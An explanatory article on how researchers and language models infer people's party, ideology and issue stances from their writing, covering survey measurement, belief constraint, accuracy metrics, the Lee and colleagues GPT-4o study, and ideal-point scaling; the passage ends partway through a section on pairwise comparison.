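# Inferring political ideology, partisanship and specific beliefs from a person's writing

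## Party, ideology and belief, and how each is measured

Political inference from text means estimating a person's politics from what they have written, whether or not the writing is about politics. The text might be social media posts, a restaurant review or a request to a chatbot for help with a letter. For years researchers did this with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can attempt it from a plain instruction without any examples. Opinion researchers and political advertisers can use these estimates, and an assistant that infers its user's politics may answer that user differently.

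A person's politics includes their party, general ideology and opinions on particular issues. Surveys distinguish these, and anyone checking whether an inference was right must do so too.

Partisanship is a person's attachment to a political party, and pollsters measure it by asking. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that 45% of American adults chose "independent" when asked whether they identified as Republican, Democrat or independent. When interviewers then asked the independents which party they leaned towards, only 10% of all adults still had no preference. A researcher who excludes all independents therefore loses nearly half the population, while counting leaners as partisans keeps about nine tenths of it but treats a faint preference as a loyalty.

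Ideology is a person's general position on a political dimension, usually left to right, which researchers treat as a point on a scale. Researchers can ask people to label themselves, as Gallup does with a range from "very liberal" to "very conservative". In 2025, 35% of adults placed themselves on the conservative side, 28% on the liberal side and 33% in the middle. Researchers can also ask many policy questions and compute a position from the answers, much as political scientists compute legislators' positions from their recorded votes. The two methods give different results. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) reviews work by Ellis and Stimson, who noted that the American public is consistently more liberal in its answers on issues than in the labels it chooses.

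A stance is narrower than party or ideology. It is a position for, against or neutral towards one named target, such as a gun law or a senator.

Ruth, an invented voter, votes for Democrats at every election and tells pollsters she is a moderate. She wants the government to expand Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and to tax high incomes more. She also wants much less immigration and opposes any new restriction on guns. Her label is common among Democrats, 32% of whom call themselves moderate and another 8% conservative, according to Gallup. Suppose a program processes her posts about hospital staffing and correctly classifies her as a Democrat. If it also classified her as liberal, it would contradict her own description of herself, and if it inferred that she favours gun control, it would be wrong about her belief. "Moderate" would match her label, but anyone who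 took the word to mean that she wants a compromise on each issue would be wrong about all four.

Researchers disagree about how many self-described or computed moderates resemble Ruth. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, examined a statistical method that had placed about three quarters of American voters on a single liberal–conservative line and treated those near the middle as centrists. The method could classify each voter in only three ways: somewhere on the line, at one shared point for everyone with non-ideological views, or among people who answer at random. A line can fit many more patterns of answers than a point can, so voters with mixed views tend to be placed on the line by default, often near its middle. In simulated data with two separate groups of issues, the method labelled voters who were conservative on one group and liberal on the other as moderates. A score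 in the middle of the scale is therefore poor evidence of centrist beliefs, though the criticism does not establish how many true centrists there are.

### Belief constraint

Whether Ruth is typical depends on what political scientists call belief constraint. Philip Converse's essay *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) introduced the idea and defined it as "the success we would have in predicting" a person's other political attitudes from one we already know. Little of this constraint comes from logic. Converse argued that a small number of politically active people combine positions into packages, and that everyone else learns "what goes with what" only as far as the information reaches them. Someone who has not learned it can adopt a package's label without holding most of its positions. One man in Converse's interviews called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists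 stood for the working man against the rich, yet he felt strongly that electric power and housing should be left to private business.

To measure constraint, Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate, using similar questions on seven issues ranging from federal housing to foreign aid. He used a coefficient that is near 0 when two answers are unrelated and near 1 when they are closely related. The coefficient between pairs of domestic issues averaged 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. The coefficient between issues and party preference averaged 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public. So in 1958, an observer could infer very little about a voter's policy views from the voter's party.

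People's policy views also changed over time. Converse compared interviews with the same people, usually about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected if they had answered at random. Party identification was far more stable than any of the policy answers.

The main reply, from Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder in *The Strength of Issues* (2008), is that a single survey question measures an opinion with a lot of error, and that people look much more consistent when researchers average many questions on the same broad subject. Freeder, Lenz and Turney tested this in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019). Among 475 Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976, averaging four economic questions raised the correlation between the two interviews from 0.43 to 0.61. With the same averaging, the correlation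 was 0.88 among people who could correctly place the presidential candidates relative to each other on all four issues, but only 0.36 among those who could do so on none. Both groups answered the same questions, so error in the questions cannot explain most of the gap. Freeder and colleagues concluded that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), turned the argument into shares. They used a survey that put the same policy questions to Americans in January and February 2014, and modelled each answer as a sum:

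answer = βθ + ν + ε

Here θ is the person's position on one left–right dimension and β is how strongly the issue depends on that dimension. The term ν is the part of the person's lasting view of the issue that θ does not predict, and ε is whatever changed between the interviews. On average, the ideological part accounted for 14% of the variation in answers, the lasting personal part for 42% and the unstable part for 45%. Medicare was the most ideological issue. Immigration was the most personal, because people had firm views on it that their other opinions hardly predicted. Correctly placing Ruth somewhat left of centre therefore helps a program predict her view of Medicare, but gives it almost no help with her view of immigration.

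If ideology accounts for 14% of the variation in citizens' answers, its correlation with an answer is the square root of 0.14, or about 0.37. On a question that splits the public in half, and with the normal distributions used in the model, someone who knew a citizen's exact ideological position would guess the right side about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For state legislators, among whom Lauderdale and colleagues put the ideological share at 55%, the same calculation gives about 77%. Both figures assume the exact position is known, but a program working from text has only an estimate of it.

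Adding a second ideological dimension raised the share explained from 14% to 24%. A single dimension explained 23% among people with high political knowledge and 12% among the rest. According to Coppock and Green's (2022) summary of the research, constraint seems to have grown since the 1950s, though ordinary voters' opinions remain weakly correlated across policy areas. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds most respondents highly inconsistent on the questions of the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

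Social views, moreover, predict economic views better in the United States than in most other countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys from 155 countries and compared people's social and economic positions in 96 of them. The median correlation was 0.01. The United States had the highest, at 0.54, while in Hungary the correlation was slightly negative, meaning social conservatives there leaned a little to the economic left. The American figure looks high beside the 14% of Lauderdale and colleagues, but it relates two broad scales built from many questions, which averages out much of the noise in single answers. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation on one scale unexplained by the other. A method that infers economic views from social ones may work tolerably on Americans but fail almost everywhere else.

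People's economic and social positions are also only loosely related in what they write to chatbots. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model to score the positions that users expressed on each dimension in three public collections of AI conversations. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.36.

Language models appear to greatly overestimate constraint. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), three models received the demographic profile, party and ideology of real survey respondents and answered the survey in their place. The models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in human samples, and party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three on every statistic. The models were simulating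 respondents, not reading their writing, so the figures do not carry over directly. But a model that correctly identified Ruth as a Democrat and inferred her other views with this much constraint would probably get her views on guns and immigration wrong.

### Ground truth

To score an inference, a researcher needs ground truth, an independent record of the person's politics. None of the available records is complete.

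Self-report in a survey comes closest to the definitions of partisanship and of ideology as a label. It is less reliable for stances, because people's answers change. If 65% of people take the same side of an issue when asked again two years later, then even their own earlier answers mispredict the other 35%, and a program should not be faulted for doing no better. Self-report in an online profile is cheaper to collect, but it leaves out everyone who keeps politics off their profile, and those people may well be harder to classify.

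Voting records are harder to fake. In the United States, public voter files show who voted and, in many states, which party they registered with, but never how they voted. Legislators' votes are public in full, but legislators' opinions are unusually constrained.

Researchers can label thousands of people by their membership of a partisan forum, but this method mislabels members who joined to argue with the others and leaves out the many people who don't join such forums.

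Human annotators can label any text, but their labels record how a reader interprets it and miss any beliefs the writer doesn't show. Annotators also find some judgements harder than others. On 3,000 hand-coded chatbot messages, Zu found that the language model and the human coding agreed 85% of the time on whether a message was political. Where both had called it political, they agreed on its exact topic only 61% of the time. For the ideology scores, Zu reports a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75 between two language models, which is evidence that the models are consistent with each other but not that they are accurate.

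### Scores

A program scores ten invented people from 0 to 1 on how likely each is to be a Republican, and labels anyone who scores above 0.5 a Republican. The self-placement column runs from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative).

| Person | Actual party | Self-placement | Program's score | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Democrat | 2 | 0.05 | Democrat |
| 2 | Democrat | 1 | 0.10 | Democrat |
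| 3 | Democrat | 3 | 0.20 | Democrat |
| 4 | Democrat | 2 | 0.30 | Democrat |
| 5 | Democrat | 1 | 0.45 | Democrat |
| 6 (Ruth) | Democrat | 3 | 0.55 | Republican |
| 7 | Democrat | 2 | 0.65 | Republican |
| 8 | Republican | 4 | 0.40 | Democrat |
| 9 | Republican | 3 | 0.75 | Republican |
| 10 | Republican | 5 | 0.90 | Republican |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here seven of ten, or 0.70. A program that ignores the text and always answers "Democrat" also scores 0.70, because seven of the ten people are Democrats. If nine of the ten were Democrats, it would score 0.90.

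Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers within each party, so a program can't score well by always guessing the larger party. The program correctly identifies five of the seven Democrats and two of the three Republicans, and scores 0.69. The rival identifies all of the Democrats but none of the Republicans, and scores 0.50.

Macro F1 also penalises false alarms. For each party, recall is the share of its members that the program identifies, and precision is the share of people the program assigns to that party who actually belong to it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For Republicans, precision is two of four and recall is two of three, so F1 is 0.57. For Democrats, F1 is 0.77. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.67. The rival's macro F1 is 0.41 because its F1 for Republicans is zero.

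AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly drawn Republican has a higher score than a randomly drawn Democrat, so it depends only on the ranking and not on the 0.5 cut-off. The table contains 21 pairs of a Republican and a Democrat, and the Republican scores higher in 18 of them, for an AUC of 0.86. The rival gives everyone the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5, the level expected by chance. The program's AUC is well above its accuracy because the program ranks people well but the 0.5 cut-off is poorly placed. With a cut-off of 0.7, it would have named nine of the ten correctly.

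Researchers usually score predictions of a position on a scale with a correlation, because there is no right or wrong class to count. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The correlation between the program's scores and the self-placements is 0.58, but it falls to 0.18 among the seven Democrats alone. Most of the program's apparent skill at predicting ideology comes from telling the parties apart, and it can barely order people within one party.

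When one class is rare, a program can achieve high accuracy by always guessing the common one. Zu found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million AI conversations, so by that count a program that called every conversation non-political would be about 96% accurate but would find none of the political ones. On the hand-coded messages, Zu's classifier found 1,188 of the 1,287 that humans had labeled political, a recall of 0.92. It labeled 1,543 messages political in all, so its precision was 0.77.

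## How ordinary writing reveals party alignment

Researchers were inferring people's politics from their online behaviour well before language models could do it. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted private traits, including party, from people's Facebook likes. An early method for analysing text was to count phrases. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2010 study of American newspapers that began with congressional speeches. Republicans said "death tax" and "war on terror" far more often than Democrats did, so a newspaper that often used such phrases counted as leaning right. Other researchers trained classifiers on posts by people whose politics they knew.

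These classifiers' accuracy depended heavily on whose writing they were tested on. Some that used tweets were more than 90% accurate, but mostly on politicians and openly political accounts. On ordinary users, the same techniques were right barely 65% of the time. A classifier may also rely on a cue that has little to do with how someone writes. *C-QUERI* (2025) trained BERT, an early language model, to classify questions from congressional hearings by the party of the member who asked them. Accuracy was 92% with speaker names left in and 59% with them removed, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger party.

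*LLMs Left, right, and center* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT identified the party of US senators from single tweets more accurately than human experts did. Senators write about politics as part of their job, so their party may be easier to infer than an ordinary writer's.

### Two sets of partisans

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on ordinary people's writing, which was often not about politics. They tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

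Some of the writing came from Debate.org, a website where two people argued for and against a proposition over several rounds. Members could state their party on their profile, and 3,511 debaters had listed themselves as Republicans (1,776) or Democrats (1,735). They took part in 18,602 debates between 2007 and 2018. Lee and colleagues treated everything one person wrote in one debate as a single text, which gave them 22,265 texts. The person who started a debate chose one of 23 categories for it, such as Politics, Religion or Music. The researchers labeled debates in the Politics category "political" and all others "general".

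Reddit, a site made up of topical forums called subreddits, has no field for users to list their party. The researchers instead used two partisan subreddits, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and in September 2024 collected the comments on each one's 1,000 most popular posts of the month. Reddit users vote comments up or down, and they tend to vote down people who visit a partisan forum to argue with its members, so the researchers excluded anyone whose comments had a negative average score. They drew 1,000 of the remaining people from each forum and labelled them Republican or Democrat accordingly.

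Lee and colleagues then gathered up to 100 recent comments by each person from all over Reddit. They discarded comments that were very short, very long or from the two source forums, and joined each person's remaining comments within a subreddit into one text. This left 45,960 texts by 1,992 people. GPT-4o used the subreddits' descriptions to sort them into the 23 Debate.org categories.

To check the Reddit labels, five of the authors read 50 well-received comments from the two partisan forums, each with the title of the post it answered, and guessed each writer's party. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority guess was right for 46 of the 50 comments. This shows that popular comments in a partisan forum sound partisan. It is weaker evidence about the commenters' own party identification, because a conservative who had given up on the Republican Party could still comment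 in r/Conservative and would be labeled a Republican. On both sites, the test covers only people who had shown which side they were on.

### From text to label

GPT-4o had to choose whether the writer's position aligned more with the Republican Party or the Democratic Party, and rate its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 5. It received one text at a time and no examples. Llama often broke the required answer format, so its prompt included two examples, a sentence in favour of universal healthcare labelled Democratic and one in favour of lower business taxes labelled Republican. With these prompts, both models gave usable answers for at least 96% of the texts.

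Because the prompt had no option for "can't tell", GPT-4o assigned a party even to text unrelated to politics. Its confidence levels partly make up for this, since its least confident labels were about as good as coin flips, with a macro F1 near 0.5, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. Confidence levels were spread fairly evenly on Debate.org, but most were low on Reddit, where people write more casually.

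A person usually has several texts, and Lee and colleagues compared three ways of combining their labels:

- **Majority vote** takes the most frequent label and ignores confidence.
- **Confidence weighting** gives each Republican label a value of 1 and each Democratic label a value of 0, then takes an average in which more confident labels count for more.
- **Highest confidence** discards every text except those with the highest confidence that the person's texts received, then takes a majority vote among what is left.

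Suppose someone has commented on fishing, car repair and football, and the model labels these texts Republican with confidence 2, 2 and 1. It labels the same person's comments on religion and on health insurance Democratic, with confidence 5 and 4. By majority vote the person is a Republican, three to two. The confidence-weighted average is

(2 + 2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 4) = 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36

which rounds to 0, so the person is a Democrat. The highest-confidence rule keeps only the comment on religion and also gives Democrat.

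The two rules that use confidence can also disagree with each other. If a person has one Republican label with confidence 5 and two Democratic labels with confidence 4 each, the highest-confidence rule gives Republican. The weighted average is 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.38, which gives Democrat.

### Why several texts help

A simple majority vote can combine weak guesses into a better one. If a model makes nine independent guesses about a person, each with a 62% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 77% of the time. With more guesses, that percentage rises further.

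The calculation assumes that errors on different texts are independent, which is rarely true when the same person wrote them. A Democrat who hunts, drives a pickup truck and lives in rural Texas may write about all three, and a model that associates them with Republicans will make the same mistake three times. A model may also tend to answer "Democratic" whenever a text contains no political signal. It will then classify people who write mostly about cooking and video games as Democrats, however many texts they have.

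The human check shows the same effect on a small scale. If five annotators were each right 85% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right on about 97% of comments. The actual figure was 92%. The gap is imprecise because there were only 50 comments, but it would be expected if some comments misled several readers at once.

Taking a model's confidence into account can help avoid errors shared across texts. If the model has low confidence when it infers party from texts about fishing and high confidence when it infers party from texts about health insurance, it can disregard twenty misleading fishing texts and rely on one revealing text about health insurance.

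### How accurate the labels were

The macro F1 scores for GPT-4o were as follows. The scores for a whole person use the highest-confidence rule.

| Texts | Single text | Whole person |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, general | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, general | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, political | 0.776 | 0.829 |

Llama was weaker. On single texts of all kinds it scored 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534 on Reddit, where GPT-4o scored 0.647 and 0.624.

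The largest improvement was on general Reddit texts, where the score rose from 0.606 to 0.799. Because the two parties were almost equally represented, 0.799 corresponds to about four in five people classified correctly. The rest were misclassified even though everyone in the sample had taken part in a partisan forum.

Most of the improvement seems to come from selecting a few revealing texts. Reddit users had 21 general texts on average, and the highest-confidence rule used only 2.4 of them. The model has more chances to find a revealing text when someone writes more, which probably explains why the improvement was much smaller on Debate.org, where the average person had about five general texts.

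Another part of the study supports this. Lee and colleagues compared the language models with trained classifiers by scoring both on one fifth of the data at a time, and GPT-4o's highest-confidence score on general Reddit texts fell from 0.799 to 0.689. The drop suggests that each person's texts were divided among the fifths, leaving around four general texts per person in each.

On single general texts, GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than classifiers trained for the task. Lee and colleagues trained five standard kinds of classifier on the other four fifths of the data, representing each text either by its words or by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. On single general texts from Debate.org, the best classifier scored 0.612 and GPT-4o scored 0.619. On those from Reddit, the scores were 0.579 and 0.606. When the researchers combined each Reddit user's general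 texts, the best classifier scored 0.619 and GPT-4o scored 0.693 with confidence weighting.

But Lee and colleagues pooled the trained classifiers' predictions only by majority vote, and under that rule GPT-4o scored 0.642. Their stated reason is that these classifiers don't generate confidence scores, although two of the five, naive Bayes and logistic regression, produce a probability for each label that could have served as one. The gap might be smaller if GPT-4o and the classifiers were compared under the same pooling rules.

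Some of the trained classifiers' success on Debate.org may have come from the site's most active members, whose arguments could appear in both the training and the test data. When Lee and colleagues limited each member to ten texts, the classifiers' best score on single general texts fell from 0.612 to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly to 0.628. GPT-4o also did not need training on writers labelled by party, which is probably a bigger change from earlier methods than the gain in accuracy.

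### How much of the "general" writing was political

On Reddit, the "general" category covered every subreddit that GPT-4o had not classified as Politics, including r/FOXNEWS (classified as News), r/climateskeptics (Science), r/Anarcho_Capitalism (Philosophy) and r/MarchAgainstNazis (Society). A high score on comments from these subreddits would be weak evidence that the model can infer party from small talk.

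Lee and colleagues tested for this. They trained a filter to recognise political text using half of the people, then removed whatever it flagged from the general texts of the other half. On the remaining texts, GPT-4o's highest-confidence score was 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit, compared with 0.685 and 0.799 on everyone's unfiltered texts. The filter was mediocre on Reddit (macro F1 of 0.67), so some political comments probably got through. GPT-4o can therefore infer party from text with little open politics, but its accuracy on truly non-political Reddit comments is probably well below 0.80.

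The results on the filtered texts also show that majority voting helps little when it ignores confidence. GPT-4o scored 0.578 on a single general Reddit text and 0.613 by majority vote. If we treat these scores as accuracies, the majority of about twenty independent guesses at 0.578 would be correct roughly three quarters of the time. Majority voting therefore missed most of the gain that independent guesses would have brought, and the highest-confidence rule recovered much of it.

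### Which topics give people away

Religion was among the most revealing subjects after politics. GPT-4o scored 0.742 on a person's Debate.org texts about religion, almost equal to its 0.750 on texts about politics. Science followed at 0.698 and health at 0.687. Sports, music, fashion and films were much less informative.

The ranking was similar for both models, with a correlation between their scores across categories of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. GPT-4o's rankings on the two sites were also similar, with a correlation of 0.67, even though Debate.org hosted formal debates that ended in 2018 and the Reddit comments were casual and from around 2024. A quirk of one model or website would not produce this pattern. Entertainment topics revealed more on Reddit, though, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is because lifestyle had become more politicised by then.

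On Debate.org, GPT-4o did better in categories closer to politics. Its performance correlated with how closely a category's debate titles resembled political ones in meaning (0.62) and with how many members the category shared with the political debates (0.63). These two explanations are hard to separate. People who follow politics use political language in other discussions too, so their presence both makes a category resemble politics and fills it with recognisable partisans.

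The result is also less surprising than detecting party in anything a person writes would be, because a Debate.org text on religion might well be an argument about school prayer or same-sex marriage. The inference is much weaker for someone who posts only about basketball.

### Which words give people away

For each word in a category, Lee and colleagues also averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained it. The average was low for words such as "penny" in economics, "foods" in health and "car" in the car forums. It was high for words such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also for "Tesla" in the car forums, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. GPT-4o also classified texts with high-confidence words more accurately.

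The researchers then checked whether one party used these words more than the other. They divided a word's share of all the words Republicans wrote by the sum of that share and the same share for Democrats:

f = p(Republican) ÷ [p(Republican) + p(Democrat)]

If Republicans use a word 30 times per 100,000 words and Democrats use it 10 times per 100,000, f is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means both parties use the word equally often, and a value near 0 means almost only Democrats use it.

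Democrats wrote some high-confidence words disproportionately often, including "EV", "Rivian" (a maker of electric trucks) and "Taylor Swift", so a program that only counted words could have used them too. Other high-confidence words, including "abortion" in health debates and "minimum wage" in economic ones, were about equally common in both parties. The word "abortion" alone doesn't separate Republicans from Democrats, but the rest of the sentence helps because the writer says there whether abortion should be legal.

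GPT-4o therefore seems to infer party in at least two ways. With Taylor Swift, it uses a statistical link between taste and party. With abortion, it identifies an opinion and names the party that usually holds it, so its accuracy depends on how closely opinions match party. Ruth, the Democrat from the previous section who opposes new gun restrictions, might be classified correctly from a post about Medicare but confidently misclassified as a Republican from one about guns. Under the highest-confidence rule, the gun post alone could determine her classification.

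The word analysis shows which words accompany confident and accurate labels, but it can't show that the model relied on them, because texts that mention abortion, for example, tend to contain other revealing words. To find out whether "Tesla" itself changed an answer, researchers would have to replace it with "Toyota" in the same comment and run the model again.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024. Current models are far more capable and might do better, especially at picking up indirect hints, but their measured accuracy is still limited by how much the text reveals and by errors in the labels. Some of the Reddit labels must be wrong, and in those cases a correct inference counts as an error. Tests on somewhat newer models have been hard to compare with Lee and colleagues' results, mainly because the task differs.

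Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, tested seven models on posts from politics.com, an old political forum whose members had declared their affiliation. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Given a single post, the models classified its author as left or right with between 34% and 42.5% accuracy, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

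The prompt explains most of this. It let the models answer "unknown", which could never be correct because every person in the test was on the left or the right. Lee and colleagues required a choice for every text and used the confidence score to record doubt. The low scores on politics.com therefore reflect how often the models guessed as much as how well they could infer a person's politics.

Sucu and colleagues then added a profile of the author, which a model had written from the person's earlier posts, and accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74%. The profile stated the person's apparent leaning, which the second model could often just repeat, so the result again shows that many posts are better than one. In a separate experiment, profiles built from the ten most political posts gave 66.2% accuracy and profiles built from fifty gave 70.2%, so most of the benefit came from the first ten.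 Malouf and Mullen had reached 68% on the same forum in 2008 by recording who quoted whom, without any language model.

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 only the account names of 1,384 people on X, formerly Twitter, who had answered a survey in 2018. The models could look the accounts up. They had to classify each person as liberal, moderate or conservative, which measures ideology rather than party. They inferred politics less accurately than age, gender or social class. GPT-4o was right more than half the time, but o3 was not.

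The middle category in that test combined moderates with people who called themselves somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative. It may well have held most of the sample, and if so, always answering "moderate" would have been hard to beat. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that the models named a political orientation for suspended test accounts that showed only a name and a picture. The models' accuracy on these accounts was not noticeably different from their accuracy on the others, though the numbers were small. As with the congressional transcripts, a model may answer correctly without using anything the person wrote.

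By 2026 researchers were using newer models as ready-made tools for this task. In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) classified the politics of accounts whose profiles showed an interest in American politics. They applied Lee and colleagues' highest-confidence rule with GPT-5.4 mini, grouping up to ten posts per week from each account into one text. Of the 6,123 accounts they could label, they placed 4,186 on the right, 1,729 on the left and 208 in the centre.

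The researchers had no record of the account holders' actual politics, so they compared the labels with those of a classifier trained to recognise left-leaning and right-leaning posts. On the 3,871 accounts that both methods labelled left or right, Cohen's kappa was 0.613, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both methods split these accounts between left and right in the same proportions as they split all their accounts, they agreed on about 84% of them.

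The two methods agree fairly well, but both used the same people's posts, so they could be wrong about the same people. The study also deliberately drew half of its original sample from accounts that claimed to be in the United States while X placed them elsewhere. If an account run from Nigeria posts about American politics, its label describes the side the account presents, and its operator may have no attachment to either party.

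*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses agreement between models to create its labels. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, each classified the writers of Reddit posts as liberal, centrist or conservative, and the researchers kept only the posts on which the two models agreed. This removes many doubtful cases, but it also tilts the remaining data towards people whose writing fits the models' stereotype of a liberal or a conservative. A classifier tested on this data would look more accurate than it would be on everyone who posts.

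## Placing a person on an ideological scale

Some Democrats are far more liberal than others, and researchers can't distinguish them by party label alone. They need to place each person on a scale. Political scientists could estimate such positions from legislators' votes long before they could estimate them from text, and vote-based positions are still a common benchmark for language models.

### Positions from votes

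The standard method treats each legislator as a point on a line. This "ideal point" marks the policy the legislator would like best. A vote offers a choice between two outcomes, which are also points on the line. As Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, explain, the best-known version, NOMINATE, assumes that the chance of a yes vote depends on the legislator's distance from each outcome. With squared distances, a simple form of the model is

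P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k[(x − n)² − (x − y)²]))

Here x is the legislator's ideal point, y is the outcome if the bill passes, n is the outcome if it fails, and k sets how closely votes follow distance. NOMINATE uses a different curve but follows the same logic.

Suppose a bill would move policy from 0.4, on the right, to 0, in the centre, and k is 5. A legislator at −0.5 is 0.5 away from the new policy and 0.9 away from the old one. The squares of these distances are 0.25 and 0.81, so the bracket is 0.56 and the chance of a yes vote is 94%. The chance is 40% for a legislator at 0.3, who is closer to the old policy, and 8% for one at 0.8. A legislator at 0.2, halfway between the two policies, is equally likely to vote either way.

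A computer estimates the positions of all legislators and bills at once by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Legislators who nearly always vote together end up close together. The positions are only relative. The researcher decides which end of the scale to call the right, and zero is only a point near the middle of that legislature.

The model can misplace people who vote against their party for unusual reasons, because a senator who rejects a bill as too timid casts the same vote as one who rejects it as too radical. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) give the example of Bernie Sanders in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*. DW-NOMINATE, a refined version of the model, places him closer to the centre than Elizabeth Warren because he sometimes voted against the Democrats.

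Private citizens don't vote on bills, but their survey answers can take the place of votes. If we multiply out the squares in the formula, x² cancels and leaves a linear function of x, which has the same form as the term βθ in the survey model of Lauderdale and colleagues.

### Positions from word counts

Researchers first estimated positions from text by counting words. Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry introduced in 2003, starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows. If a left-wing manifesto at −1 uses "tax" 10 times per 10,000 words and a right-wing manifesto at +1 uses it 30 times, the word's score is (10 × −1 + 30 × 1) ÷ 40, or 0.5. A new text's position is the average score of its words. Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that a word's count depends on the length of the text, how common the word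 is, and the text's position multiplied by a weight for that word. It then estimates the positions and weights that best fit the counts. The resulting scale is whatever dimension best separates the texts' vocabularies, which may be topic or style rather than ideology.

Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, estimated topics and political positions together so that their model could compare the words people use on the same subject. Using only tweets, the model arranged the 2020 Democratic presidential candidates from progressive to moderate.

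Word counts are a poor measure of how strong a position is. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) compares a line from Marx's *Das Kapital* that likens capital to a vampire feeding on labour with a British Liberal Democrat promise to review the living wage. Both favour workers, but a program that counts words will struggle to detect what any reader can see, that Marx's line is further left.

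### Asking for a score

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave language models a tweet by a member of the US Congress and asked where it stood between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right). The models were to answer "NA" if the tweet had no political content. To place a senator, they took 100 of the senator's tweets at random from 2021 and 2022, had a model score each one separately, and averaged the numeric scores. With the best models, these averages correlated above 0.90 with positions based on the senators' votes.

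They also tested 899 single tweets. About 20 people had rated each tweet without knowing who wrote it. GPT-4, whose training data ended before the tweets appeared, scored 614 of them, and its scores correlated at 0.90 with the average human rating. GPT-4 predicted another person's rating of a tweet about as well as the average rating from five other people did.

The same method works on party manifestos, applied one sentence at a time. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated it on 18 British manifestos with GPT-6 Luna, a current low-cost model from OpenAI. The results correlated with expert codings at 0.977 on economic policy and 0.952 on social policy. GPT-4o had already reached 0.98 and 0.94, so newer models have little room to improve on this task.

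Leaving out text with no political content helps. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) notes that some models gave a political score even to remarks such as "I agree". O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 score up to 250 tweets per senator and compared the averages with the positions the same model had assigned to the senators' names. The two corresponded closely for Democrats, but for Republicans only when the prompt told the model to skip non-ideological tweets and explain its reasoning before giving a score.

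Averaging also weights each issue by how often a person writes about it. Suppose Ruth, the Democrat from the first section, writes posts about Medicare that score 20 and posts about immigration that score 80. If she writes ten posts about Medicare and one about immigration, her average is about 25. If a local dispute leads her to write ten about immigration and one about Medicare instead, her average is about 75, although her views haven't changed. This matters less for senators, who comment on most issues and whose positions mostly fall on the same side of the scale.

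### Comparing pairs

A model may use a scale from 0 to 100 differently from one request to the next, so Wu and colleagues asked a simpler question. They gave ChatGPT the names, parties and states of two senators and asked which was more conservative, for all 5,151 pairs of people who served in the Senate between 2019 and 2021. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, turned the answers into a scale. It gives each senator a score λ and assumes that

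P(i is named as more conservative than j) = e^λᵢ ÷ (e^λᵢ + e^λⱼ)

If two senators' scores differ by 1, the model should name the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With a difference of 3, it should do so 95% of the time. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the answers. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score does not change these percentages.

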